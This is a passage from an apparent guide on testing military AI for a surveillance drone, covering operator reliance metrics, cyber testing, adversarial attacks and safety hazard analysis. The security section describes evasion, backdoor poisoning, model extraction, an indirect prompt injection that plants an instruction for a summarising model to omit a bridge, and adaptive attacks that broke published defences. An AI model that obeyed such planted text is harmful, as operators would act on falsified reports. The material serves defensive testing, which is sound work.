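Testers often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, which combines operators' ratings of a task's mental demand, time pressure, frustration and three other qualities into a score from 0 to 100. The System Usability Scale also gives a score from 0 to 100, based on how far operators agree with ten statements. To assess training, testers put typical users through the planned course and count how many can then do the job to standard. Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what is happening and what will probably happen next. Testers can measure it by freezing a simulator, blanking the screens and asking operators where the vehicles are and which way they are heading.

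In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) used the workload and usability scales with 142 students, who chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each mission. Average workload was 59 when the display showed the software's calculated scores and 53 when it also showed how the software had calculated them. Usability rose from 57 to 63, which still counts as only marginally acceptable.

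These procedures require typical users and realistic tasks, which matter even more when the equipment gives advice. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output. In the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found this bias and four did not. In all four, experts did tasks that fitted their jobs. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used novices. Published results are therefore an uncertain guide to how a trained crew will behave.

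### Knowing when to believe the model

Appropriate reliance means accepting the model's correct advice and rejecting its wrong advice. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Most of the reviewed experiments measured reliance by asking people to decide first, then showing them the advice and letting them change their answer.

The informative cases are those in which the operator and the model disagree at first. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines four outcomes for them, shown here with invented counts for 100 images:

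| Operator's first answer | Model's advice | Final answer | Outcome | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps own answer | Correct self-reliance | 28 |
| Right | Wrong | Follows the model | Over-reliance | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | Follows the model | Correct reliance on AI | 48 |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps own answer | Under-reliance | 12 |

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two scores. Relative AI reliance is the share of correct advice that the operator follows, here 48 of 60, or 80 per cent. Relative self-reliance is the share of wrong advice that the operator resists, here 28 of 40, or 70 per cent. Testers need both, because an operator who always followed the model would score 100 per cent on the first and zero on the second. Counting how often the operator sided with the model, 60 times in 100, is not very informative, because this operator was right on 76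 images, while one who sided with the model equally often but at random would average 52.

The method's drawback for the drone is that it makes operators examine every image before they see a flag, which busy operators may stop doing. Testers can use it in a simulator to study judgement, but in mission trials they should show the flags from the start and compare the results with those of crews who have no flags.

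Questionnaires about trust can't replace these counts. In the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, the fuller display raised trust from 2.1 to 2.6 on a five-point scale, but participants did not make significantly more accurate decisions than with the simpler one. *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) distinguishes trust, a person's attitude, from trustworthiness, a property of the system. Its proposed trustworthiness metric is a checklist of how developers built the system, so it doesn't measure operators' behaviour either.

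### Two observers who each miss one in ten

Suppose the drone's model misses 10 per cent of vehicles, and so does an operator watching the video unaided. If their misses are independent, the pair will miss only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent. But an operator who looks only where the model points will never find a vehicle the model missed, so together they will miss at least 10 per cent.

Let *m* be the model's miss rate, *c* the share of its missed vehicles that the operator finds anyway, and *r* the share of its correct flags that the operator rejects. Then:

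pair's miss rate = *m*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *m*)*r*

If *m* is 10 per cent and the operator rejects no flags, the pair misses 1 per cent when *c* is 90 per cent and 10 per cent when *c* is zero. If the operator looks only at flags and also rejects 10 per cent of the correct ones, the pair misses 19 per cent, nearly twice as many as either would miss alone.

A diligent operator's misses can also overlap with the model's, because some vehicles are hard for both to see. Suppose one vehicle in ten is under trees, and the model and the operator each miss 55 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. Each misses 10 per cent overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, about 3.3 per cent of all vehicles are missed by both, over three times the 1 per cent found by multiplying their overall miss rates.

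The overlap between the AI's evidence and the operator's can matter as much as the model's own score. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that people who treat evidence they share with an AI as independent count it twice. If they give the AI's evidence full weight but already hold more than half of it themselves, a more capable AI can make them less accurate. Training the AI to supply evidence that people lack can make the pair more accurate even if the AI's own accuracy stays the same. *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025) warns that a flawed AI can lead several operators into the same error, so adding a second operator may help less than expected.

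### A pass mark for the pair

Many programmes assume that a person will correct the machine's errors, but Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, report that testers generally don't test this assumption effectively. The formula turns it into something they can test. Suppose users will accept a pair that misses 5 per cent of vehicles. If operators find 70 per cent of the model's misses and reject 2 per cent of its correct flags, the pair misses 3 + 1.8 = 4.8 per cent. The conjecture is then that typical operators with the flags on screen do at least that well. False flags need a limit too:

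| What the model does | Metric | Acceptance criterion, each with 90 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Misses a vehicle | Share the operator finds anyway | At least 70 per cent |
| Flags a vehicle | Share the operator rejects | At most 2 per cent |
| Flags empty ground | Share the operator accepts | At most 10 per cent |

For the first row, with 100 independent trials, operators would have to find at least 77 of the missed vehicles. But ten operators with ten vehicles each don't provide 100 independent trials, because a careful operator tends to find most of their ten vehicles and a tired one only a few. If the correlation between one operator's results is 0.1, the 100 trials provide about as much information as 53 independent ones. Recruiting more operators helps more than showing each one more images, but Helmer and colleagues say that most tests get tens of participants at best.

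A second group of operators should search for the same 100 vehicles without flags. If they find 85 and the operators with flags find 60, the flags have drawn attention away from the rest of the picture. If both groups find 60, the vehicles are hard to see.

### How often people follow wrong advice

The closest military evidence comes from West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 236 cadets had seven or ten seconds to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy. They answered, received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could then change their answer. The comparison group was 702 members of the public of similar age and education. On the easier pictures, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. When only trials with wrong advice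 were counted, the estimates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for differences such as practice scores. Trust scores would not have predicted this, since the cadets' average was slightly higher than the public's.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that training helped the cadets, but did not test this. The cadets were also better at the task. They got 77 per cent right during practice, while the public got 52 per cent, close to chance. The two groups took the survey three years apart.

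The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45 per cent of trials. That probably overstates under-reliance. The 516 cadet trials are about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice, so they seem to include rounds in which the cadet agreed with the AI from the start and kept the same answer, which isn't a rejection.

An earlier experiment found far more reliance. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave 135 people a simulated drone-strike task with a robot adviser whose answers were random. People reversed 58 per cent of their identifications when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent. The task did not imitate military procedure, and people had to rely on their memory of briefly shown images. In West Point's easier pictures, the features participants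 needed were in view, so operators may resist wrong advice better when they can check it.

Expertise reduces the harm from wrong advice but does not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller effect when 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images. Wrong advice overturned a correct first estimate in about 7 per cent of cases, while overall performance improved. Time pressure made these errors larger but no more frequent. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026),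 reviewers of court judgments caught most of the AI's mistakes and gained more from its good advice than they lost from the bad.

Explanations have had modest effects. In the uncrewed-vehicle task, advice raised accuracy from 85 to 89 per cent. Explanatory displays raised it by a further half a standard deviation when operators also had advice. They did not raise it without advice, though the displays' effects with and without advice did not differ significantly. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, found no accuracy gain from explanations among 73 students, but found one when they pooled their group's studies.

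People can rely on a system more appropriately overall without catching more of its errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but people overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A tester who reported only the overall gain would miss this. Showing the model's confidence may not solve this problem either, even if the model is well calibrated. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) found in an experiment with 131 students that when the software showed lower confidence, people rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its correct advice.

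### What the manual asks of operators

The Department of Defense's operational test manual for AI tells testers to evaluate several human-machine qualities, but gives no pass marks for them. It also uses "workload" to mean how much work the system can handle, so a test plan that followed it literally could leave out the operator's workload.

| Quality in the manual | Possible measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
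| Usability | System Usability Scale, errors and time taken | Accepted |
| Predicting and interpreting the system's actions | Operators forecast what the model will do with new images | No standard measure |
| Recognising unexpected behaviour | Share of faults noticed, and rate of false reports | Standard statistics, no agreed pass mark |
| Reacting to it in time | Share of correct responses within the time available | Accepted for alarms, harder for silent faults |

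A prediction test needs equal numbers of the model's successes and failures, or an operator could score well by always predicting success. The manual's questions also cover behaviour outside the expected performance envelope, so some of the images should come from conditions the model was not built for, such as snow.

To measure recognition, Gegoff and colleagues asked people after each mission whether the software's information had been accurate. They answered correctly 94 per cent of the time without advice and 93 per cent with it.

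Testers can easily measure how quickly an operator reacts to an alarm, but no alarm sounds when the system misses a truck. In that case, they can start the clock when the truck comes into view. If it stays in view for 20 seconds, they should report the share of operators who find it in that time, because an average of 12 seconds could leave out several operators who never found it.

### Why testers must insert faults

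If one image in 50 contains a vehicle and the model misses one vehicle in ten, an operator will encounter one miss per 500 images on average. Encountering 100 misses would take 50,000 images, or about 139 hours at ten seconds each, and ten times as long if the model missed only one vehicle in a hundred. Testers therefore have to insert faults deliberately, in a simulator or on a range where a wrong decision harms nobody.

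The simplest way to test whether operators catch vehicles the model missed is to remove the flag from some that it found, but this overstates how well operators perform. In the example with trees, a diligent operator would find 90 per cent of vehicles chosen at random but only about 68 per cent of those the model missed, because more of the missed vehicles are under trees. Testers should use real misses from earlier trials instead.

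The frequency of faults also matters, because frequent faults may keep operators unusually alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids of varying accuracy. In Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, the software gave wrong advice on 17.5 per cent of missions, and the radiologists received wrong suggestions for 12 of their last 40 mammograms. The first ten suggestions the radiologists received were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and a military test could use a much longer fault-free period.

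Testers should score the first fault separately, because after it the operator has reason to be suspicious. Each operator meets only one first fault, so the estimate of how many operators notice it will be rough. If 16 of 20 do, testers can be 90 per cent confident only that at least about 64 per cent of such operators would. Some inserted errors should be harmless, as in the uncrewed-vehicle experiments, so that operators don't learn to reject the advice whenever they see a glitch.

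### When the results go out of date

A model update can make the operator and model perform worse together even if the model itself improves. Suppose the model's miss rate falls from 10 to 5 per cent, but operators come to trust the new version and find only 30 per cent of its misses instead of 70 per cent. Their combined miss rate then rises from 3 to 3.5 per cent, ignoring any correct flags that operators reject. Helmer and colleagues similarly point out that a model with 95 per cent reliability can be worse in use than one with 90 per cent if people struggle to correct its errors.

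An update can also make an operator's experience misleading. A crew that has learned to search snowy fields by eye may not know that the retrained model now misses vehicles beside hedges. Even if the model doesn't change, operators may become less watchful after months of good advice, or may learn the model's weak spots with practice. Raees and Papangelis found little research on how reliance develops over time, so testers can't calculate from an initial trial how it will change.

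Changes in operators' habits should therefore trigger a retest, as model updates and drift do. So should changes to the interface or to who is accountable for mistakes, because the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with both, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). For the drone, testers could run a short simulator session with new inserted faults after each such change and again after a few months of use, which would cost far less than repeating the full trial.

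## Security: cyber testing and attacks on the model

Testers who insert faults to check an operator's alertness choose what goes wrong and when, but in war the enemy makes those choices and can try again after a failed attack. Military cyber testers have long imitated such opponents, and most of their methods still work on the networks and software around a model. Testers need different measurements and pass marks for attacks on what the model has learned.

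### The steps of a cyber test

The Department of Defense (DoD, or DoW in its newer documents) wants cyber testing to begin while a system is still being designed. DoW's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) took effect on 25 February 2026 and covers everything from research prototypes to equipment already in service.

Testers first map the attack surface, which is every point where an attacker could reach the system. For the drone, these include the radio link, the maintenance laptop, the contractor's servers and the people who load new software. Next, in a mission-based cyber risk assessment, operators, engineers, and specialists playing attackers and defenders wargame a mission, work out which attack paths would do the most damage to the mission, and rank those paths for testing.

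Testers next run cooperative tests with the developers' help. They scan for known flaws, try to exploit the ones they find, and record how far each one gets them. The developers make repairs, and the testers attack again to confirm that each repair works and hasn't introduced a new flaw. The manual forbids testers from skipping a component just because they know it will fail.

In the adversarial assessment, a team imitates a real enemy's methods to attack a unit while it tries to carry out its mission with its usual operators and network defenders. DoD's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024) sets the rules for this stage. Testers evaluate whether the unit prevents the attack, limits the damage and recovers. They log every attempt, including failures, and record the tool, the level of access and the time spent at the keyboard. They may also grant the attackers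 a step that would be too slow or dangerous to carry out. This is called a white card, and testers must report each one.

### The ordinary software around a model

This sequence works unchanged for most of the drone. Smith, Martinez and colleagues fit a learned component into an eight-step red-team assessment in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, a 2023 paper from Sandia National Laboratories. They point out that an attacker may not need to understand machine learning. Someone with access to the right files could replace the saved model, change a stored setting, or alter the data on its way to the model.

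An intruder could raise the minimum score for flagging a vehicle from 0.5 to 0.99. The camera would still appear to work, but it would flag almost nothing. Ordinary precautions deal with this. The drone can check a digital signature on the settings file at start-up, and the unit can limit who may change the file. A tester can change one character in the file and see whether the drone still starts.

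Traditional supply-chain testing carries over, and only the list of items to check needs to grow. DoW tells testers to establish where software libraries, firmware and hardware came from. For the camera, they should also establish the origin of the training images, the company that labelled them, and any ready-made model the developers started from.

The manual covers the model itself only briefly. Its table of attack surfaces has one row for AI, which mentions poisoned data, altered analytics and model extraction. None of the manual's 26 types of test is specific to AI.

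### Attacks that need no software flaw

A model can fail under attack even if all the code around it is correct. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of such attacks, classifies them by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle when the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. Four kinds of attack matter most here.

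| Attack | Result | What the attacker must control | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | A wrong answer on a chosen input | The scene, or the image data | Anything from the full model to only its general purpose |
| Poisoning | A model that learned the wrong thing | Some training data, or the model file | Roughly how developers will use the data |
| Extraction | A copy of the model, or facts about its training data | Many inputs, with sight of the outputs | Little at the start |
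| Indirect prompt injection | A language model that follows the attacker's instructions | Text that the model will read | What task the model is doing |

Evasion uses adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered to make the model err. An attacker who has the camera model's parameters can calculate which changes would lower its vehicle score the most. An attacker who can only submit images and read the scores has to search for effective changes, and the search takes longer if the attacker sees only whether a flag appears.

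Crude poisoning makes a model worse at everything, so ordinary test data will reveal it. A backdoor is harder to find, because the poisoned model behaves normally until a trigger appears. If the trigger is a certain mark on a truck's roof, the model could keep its 90 per cent recall on an independent test dataset that contains no such mark. Random searching is unlikely to find the trigger, because a mark made of 20 black or white squares can take more than a million forms, before counting variations in size or position. Testers therefore depend heavily on knowing who could have altered the training data.

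Attackers usually extract a model by sending it many inputs and studying the outputs. They might find it easier to recover a crashed drone and read the parameters from the drone's memory. Existing tests of anti-tamper measures apply to this hardware problem.

An enemy could attack a language model that summarises patrol reports by planting a document containing an instruction to leave a certain bridge out of the summary. Conventional programs can keep commands separate from data, but a language model receives both as text.

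### Why a patch doesn't close the finding

Conventional vulnerability testing looks for flaws that are either present or absent. If a tester finds a flaw in version 3.1 and the developer patches it in version 3.2, repeating the attack once may be enough to show that it no longer works.

A painted pattern that hides 30 per cent of vehicles from the camera doesn't fit this scheme. The weakness is a rate, so testers need one sample to measure it and another to check the repair. Developers can retrain the model on pictures of the pattern, but the enemy can then design a new one against the retrained model. Retraining may also make the model worse elsewhere, as the snow update did beside hedges.

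Altered images that fool one model often fool others trained on similar data. An enemy could therefore train its own model on public aerial photographs and use it to develop a pattern that may also fool the military's detector. Buying a second detector from another supplier might not help much if both suppliers trained on the same pictures.

Average error rates are also misleading for security, because the enemy can choose the conditions. In the earlier snow example, an enemy who moves only when it snows faces a model with a 20 per cent error rate, not the 1.1 per cent average. An enemy who paints vehicles creates a condition that was never in the profile. Testers therefore need to find the highest error rate that an enemy can cause.

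### Fifty tries at 2 per cent

An attacker can also make up for a low success rate by trying often. If each independent try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

An attack that works 2 per cent of the time has a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.98^50) of succeeding at least once in 50 tries. A report that the system blocked 98 per cent of attacks would be accurate but misleading.

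To keep the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries down to 5 per cent, the system must hold the success rate per try to about 0.1 per cent or less. By the rule for clean trials, testers would need 2,921 attempts without a success to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is that low.

The formula holds only if the tries are independent. If a pattern fails because the camera can't resolve it, another 49 tries with the same pattern will fail too. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts.

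Detection changes the calculation a good deal. Suppose defenders notice a share *d* of failed tries and shut the attacker out as soon as they notice one. Each try then ends the contest in success with probability *p*, ends it in detection with probability (1 − *p*)*d*, or leaves the attacker free to try again. If the attacker never gives up, the overall chance of success is:

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

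With *p* at 2 per cent and *d* at 10 per cent, the attacker's chance of success is 17 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for 50 unwatched tries. Even defenders who notice only one failure in ten greatly reduce the danger, so a test without them will overstate it. But this applies only to attacks that leave traces in a network, and a camera's failure to flag a painted truck triggers no alert.

### Defences that passed fixed tests

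Developers often test a defence against a stored collection of known attacks. The best recent evidence that this isn't enough is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences for language models. Some were meant to stop users from drawing out harmful content, and others to stop the model from following instructions hidden in documents.

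Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attackers, who study a defence and change their methods to beat it. Their automated attacks generated inputs, scored the results, and used the best-scoring inputs to produce the next batch. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

| Defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Marking which text to trust | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
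| Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| A protective prompt tuned against known attacks | – | 96% and 98%, by two methods |
| Most of the 12 | Near zero, as first reported | Above 90% |

The human competitors succeeded in every scenario they faced, and the fixed attacks succeeded in none. Three of the 12 defences involved training the model on examples of attacks, and these weren't robust either.

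These results concern language models, but image models have a longer record of the same failure. Nasr and colleagues recount that variants of simple, known attacks have regularly broken image defences published at leading conferences. Automated methods that need little computing power outperform any human at attacking image models, but skilled people still often beat automated methods at attacking language models, so testers of language models need both.

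DoW already requires cyber test plans to define how freely the attacking team may explore the system and adjust to what it finds. A programme would therefore weaken its testing if it replaced that team with a stored list of adversarial images, which cannot adapt. The list is still useful in the regression suite, where testers can use it to check whether an update has brought back an old weakness.

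Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing resources because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort it took. They argue that a defence shouldn't be considered secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of processors can break it in 24 hours. That standard makes sense for a chatbot that stays online for years. A defence that lasts a day could still protect a two-hour patrol, provided the enemy can't start work on the attack before take-off, but an enemy that has captured a drone can.

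### Paint, distance and limited access

Sceptics have good reasons to doubt that laboratory attacks will work as well in the field. A laboratory attacker can change any pixel by any amount, but an enemy on the ground can only change the scene and must allow for weather, dust, viewing angle and blur. If each pixel of a drone's camera covers 10 centimetres of ground, a six-metre truck is 60 pixels long, and paint details much finer than 10 centimetres disappear.

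Repeated pictures now make the attacker's task harder. Suppose the drone takes ten pictures as it passes, and a pattern has an 80 per cent chance of hiding the truck in each one. If the pictures were independent, the truck would stay hidden in all ten on about 11 per cent of passes. Successive pictures are usually alike, so the real figure will be between 11 and 80 per cent, and testers should measure it over whole passes.

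The enemy also can't see the drone's outputs. One well-known automated attack on language models takes 500 rounds of 512 queries each, or 256,000 in all. At one query a second, that would take about three days of uninterrupted access, which an enemy doesn't have to a drone overhead.

Vassilev and colleagues report that people have already demonstrated increasingly sophisticated attacks on AI under real-world conditions. Their examples include a model that read stop signs as speed limits and a security system that misidentified people in glasses. Smith and colleagues show a T-shirt printed to hide its wearer from a person detector. But a shirt seen from across a room is little evidence of what would work for a truck seen from 1,000 metres. Limiting access to the model is weak protection if an enemy can practise on a similar model or a captured drone.

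DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, set up the SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) in 2025 to address this uncertainty. SABER aims to build a red team that can attack AI-enabled battlefield systems under operational conditions, combining physical, electronic and cyber methods with attacks on the model. Such a team could measure which attacks still work outside the laboratory, a question that neither the sceptics' arguments nor laboratory results can settle.

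Programmes can run a modest version of this test themselves by photographing each vehicle plain, with a random pattern, and with a pattern designed against the model. If the random pattern harms performance nearly as much as the designed one, the model has trouble with unusual paint in general. Testers should also include an ordinary camouflage net, because an enemy who can hide a truck with a cheap net has little reason to develop a pattern against the model.

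### Pass marks with an attacker budget

A conjecture such as "the camera resists adversarial attack" is testable only if it states the attacker's time, access and knowledge, because almost any model will fail against an attacker with unlimited time and access. DoD already requires each cyber test plan to state the attacker's starting access, which may be none, network only, or both network and physical. These categories are too coarse for learned components because they omit what the attacker knows about the model. An enemy who paints a truck to fool a drone's camera has no access to the drone, and so falls into the weakest category, but may know every parameter of the model.

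A fuller budget for the drone could look like this, with invented figures:

| | Limited attacker | Capable attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the model | Public reports | All parameters, from a captured drone |
| Practice | A home-made model | Unlimited queries to an exact copy |
| Effort | Two people for a week | Six people for two months |
| Control in the field | Paint and nets | Paint, nets and decoys |
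| Tries against a live patrol | 5 | 20 |

Testers should tell both attackers how the defence works. Security engineers have long assumed that an enemy will find this out, and a defence that depends on secrecy may fail once the enemy captures an aircraft.

The natural unit for the test is a whole campaign, in which one team spends its budget and either succeeds or fails. Single attempts are a poor unit because an adaptive team's fiftieth attempt is better than its first. If eight independent teams all fail, testers can say with 80 per cent confidence that no more than 20 per cent of such teams would succeed. Using two teams costs less, but if both fail, testers can rule out only success rates above 55 per cent at the same confidence. The teams need different members and ideas, or their results will not be independent. The result also needs a date because attackers will have better tools next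 year.

Success needs a definition as well. The earlier survivability criterion allowed patterns to lower recall by at most 10 percentage points, with 90 per cent confidence. Suppose a team submits its best pattern, and testers photograph *n* fresh vehicles with and without it. The model loses *L* vehicles that it found when they were plain, and gains *G* that it had missed. The measured drop is (*L* − *G*) / *n*, and an approximate upper limit on the true drop, at 90 per cent confidence, is:

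(*L* − *G*) / *n* + 1.28 × √(*L* + *G* − (*L* − *G*)² / *n*) / *n*

If 20 of 200 vehicles are lost and 4 are gained, the drop is 8 points with an upper limit of 11, so the camera fails. With 500 vehicles and the same proportions, the upper limit is 9.9 and the camera just passes. The test needs different vehicles because the team used the earlier ones to pick its best pattern.

### What the attack does to the mission

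A successful attack on the model may do little harm if the team notices it and continues without the model. In the earlier trial, the team reported 122 of 200 vehicles with the model and 96 with ordinary video. Suppose an attack goes unnoticed and the team reports only 66, because operators search mainly where the model places flags. If the team notices the attack and switches the flags off at once, it reports 96 again.

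Let *u* be the share of the patrol that passes before the crew notices the attack. If vehicles appear at a steady rate, the team reports 96 − 30*u* of them. A commander who will accept at most 10 fewer reported vehicles than from a team without the model needs *u* to be no more than a third, which gives the crew 40 minutes to notice the attack on a two-hour patrol. Testers can use this mission-based limit on recovery time and check it in a simulator with typical crews.

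| Conjecture | Metric | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|
| A capable attacker can't hide vehicles from the camera | Share of attack teams that lower recall by more than 10 points within budget | At most 20 per cent, with 80 per cent confidence |
| Crews notice an attack in time | Share of crews that notice within 40 minutes | At least 80 per cent, with 80 per cent confidence |
| An attack leaves the team little worse off than if it had no model | Share of vehicles reported, compared with ordinary video | At most 5 percentage points lower, with 90 per cent confidence |

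A system could fail the first test and still be worth fielding if it passes the other two. The reverse can also happen: if an enemy parks a few decoys and makes crews distrust the camera, the enemy has removed the model's whole benefit, 26 vehicles in this example, without hiding anything. Testers should therefore count missions on which crews switched off a model that was working properly.

### What the rules require

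DoD's AI manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), contains the strongest official requirement. It says live-fire testing must include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". Testers must also consider the larger attack surface that the data, the model and its sensors create. The drone's live-fire programme should therefore include a truck painted to deceive it, as well as missiles and jamming.

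The manual sets no attacker budget or pass mark. It misleadingly defines extraction as retrieving information or features from data with AI, which describes ordinary data analysis rather than the theft of a model. NIST's definition would serve test planners better. Because the manual excludes generative AI, it also doesn't require testing against an attack that hides instructions in text. The general cyber manuals still apply to language models, but their entries on AI omit this attack.

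DoD (2025) issued the second version of its AI cyber-risk guide in July 2025. The guide matches threats at each stage of an AI system's life with security controls, the safeguards a system needs before officials authorise it to operate. It adds no new rules, but AI systems still need the usual authorisation. Each defence organisation sets its own tolerance for risk, and the guide leaves performance standards to other documents. It can help a programme check that its training data is protected, but it doesn't set an acceptable rate of successful attacks.

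Congress has since required the Pentagon to produce a department-wide policy on AI security, including standards for testing and monitoring. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act, became law on 18 December 2025 and gave the Pentagon 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to produce the policy. It also required a report to the armed services committees on current practice and its gaps by 31 August 2026. Both deadlines have passed, but the section doesn't require the department to publish either document.

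Section 1512 lists threats including malicious code in saved model files, tampering, hidden instructions and extraction. The list is open-ended, but it doesn't name evasion, and neither does the AI row in the 2026 cyber manual. A programme that worked only from those two lists could protect its model's files thoroughly without testing for evasion, such as the use of paint to make the model misread a camera image.

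Section 1513 directs the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys from contractors, according to *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell. The framework must cover the source code, the parameters, the training data and the methods behind them. The Pentagon must then put the requirements into its procurement rules, after weighing them against how much they would slow development. A status update to Congress was due on 16 June 2026, but the framework has no deadline. Crowell notes that the Pentagon's existing cyber certification scheme for contractors grew out of the 2020 act and reached its final form only in autumn 2025. Programmes that sign contracts in the meantime will need their own clauses giving attack teams access to the model and requiring the developer to pay for retests.

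## Safety: hazard analysis, rare failures and runtime limits

Military equipment can also kill people without enemy interference. A false detection from the drone's camera could lead a headquarters to mistake a bus for a troop carrier. If the drone also has a learned autopilot that steers it around trees, masts and other aircraft, a mistake could send it into a helicopter's rotor. Safety engineers have an established procedure for finding and reducing such dangers, and most of it works on learned components. But the part written for software depends on reading code, and engineers can learn almost nothing from a neural network's code about how it classifies buses.

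### From hazard to accepted risk

The procedure comes from *MIL-STD-882E*, a standard the Department of Defense issued in 2012. *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) says Pentagon policy requires a programme's lead engineer to apply it. Engineers list the hazards, or conditions that could lead to accidental death, injury or damage. They rate each one for severity and probability, reduce the risk, check that the reductions work, and ask an authority to accept the remaining risk. They update the list for as long as the system is in service.

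A catastrophic mishap could kill someone or cost at least $10 million. A critical one could cause permanent partial disability, put three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. A marginal one could cost someone a day's work or do $100,000 of damage, and anything less is negligible. Severity and probability together give a risk level:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
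|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent or probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

If the drone costs $200,000, a crash in an empty field is marginal and a collision with a helicopter is catastrophic. "Improbable" generally means less than one in a million, but that figure needs a unit, such as per flight or per lifetime. A one-in-a-million chance of collision on each flight becomes about one in 2,000 over a lifetime of 500 flights. The standard therefore requires programmes to document their numerical definitions.

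It also ranks the ways of reducing a risk, from most to least effective. For the collision they might be:

| Order of preference | Example |
|---|---|
| Eliminate the hazard | Put the camera on a mast instead of a drone |
| Alter the design | Use a lighter airframe that does less damage |
| Add an engineered safety feature | Fit a receiver that detects nearby aircraft, and ordinary software that steers away from them |
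| Add a warning | Sound an alarm for the operator |
| Rely on procedures and training | Teach operators to check the airspace plan |

Hazard lists and this order of preference carry over to learned components because neither depends on how the autopilot reaches its decisions. Retraining should count as a design alteration only if new tests show that the dangerous error has become rarer, since retraining can also add errors elsewhere.

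For critical and catastrophic hazards, the standard advises against relying on procedures and training alone. Relying only on an operator trained to notice the camera's wrong flags to protect the bus would go against this advice. The operator could still accept a wrong flag, just as West Point cadets followed some wrong advice from an AI.

The programme's user representative must agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. Risk labels can vary between organisations. U.S. Air Force rules for the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, for example, use "medium" for the standard's "serious" level.

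### How control and severity set the rigour

Engineers can rarely estimate the probability that one software function will fail, so the standard has them rate how much control the software has instead. They combine that rating with severity to get a criticality index from 1 to 5.

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
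| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, and nothing else can step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware, but an independent safeguard has time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant, fault-tolerant | Issues commands that something else must complete, with redundant safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Informs decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
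| 5. No safety impact | Has no control and supplies no safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigour, meaning how deeply engineers must examine the software. At index 1, they analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. Index 2 drops the code analysis, and index 3 also drops the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety tests, and index 5 requires nothing further. If a programme skips index 1 work, its manager must either pay for the work or seek acceptance of a high risk.

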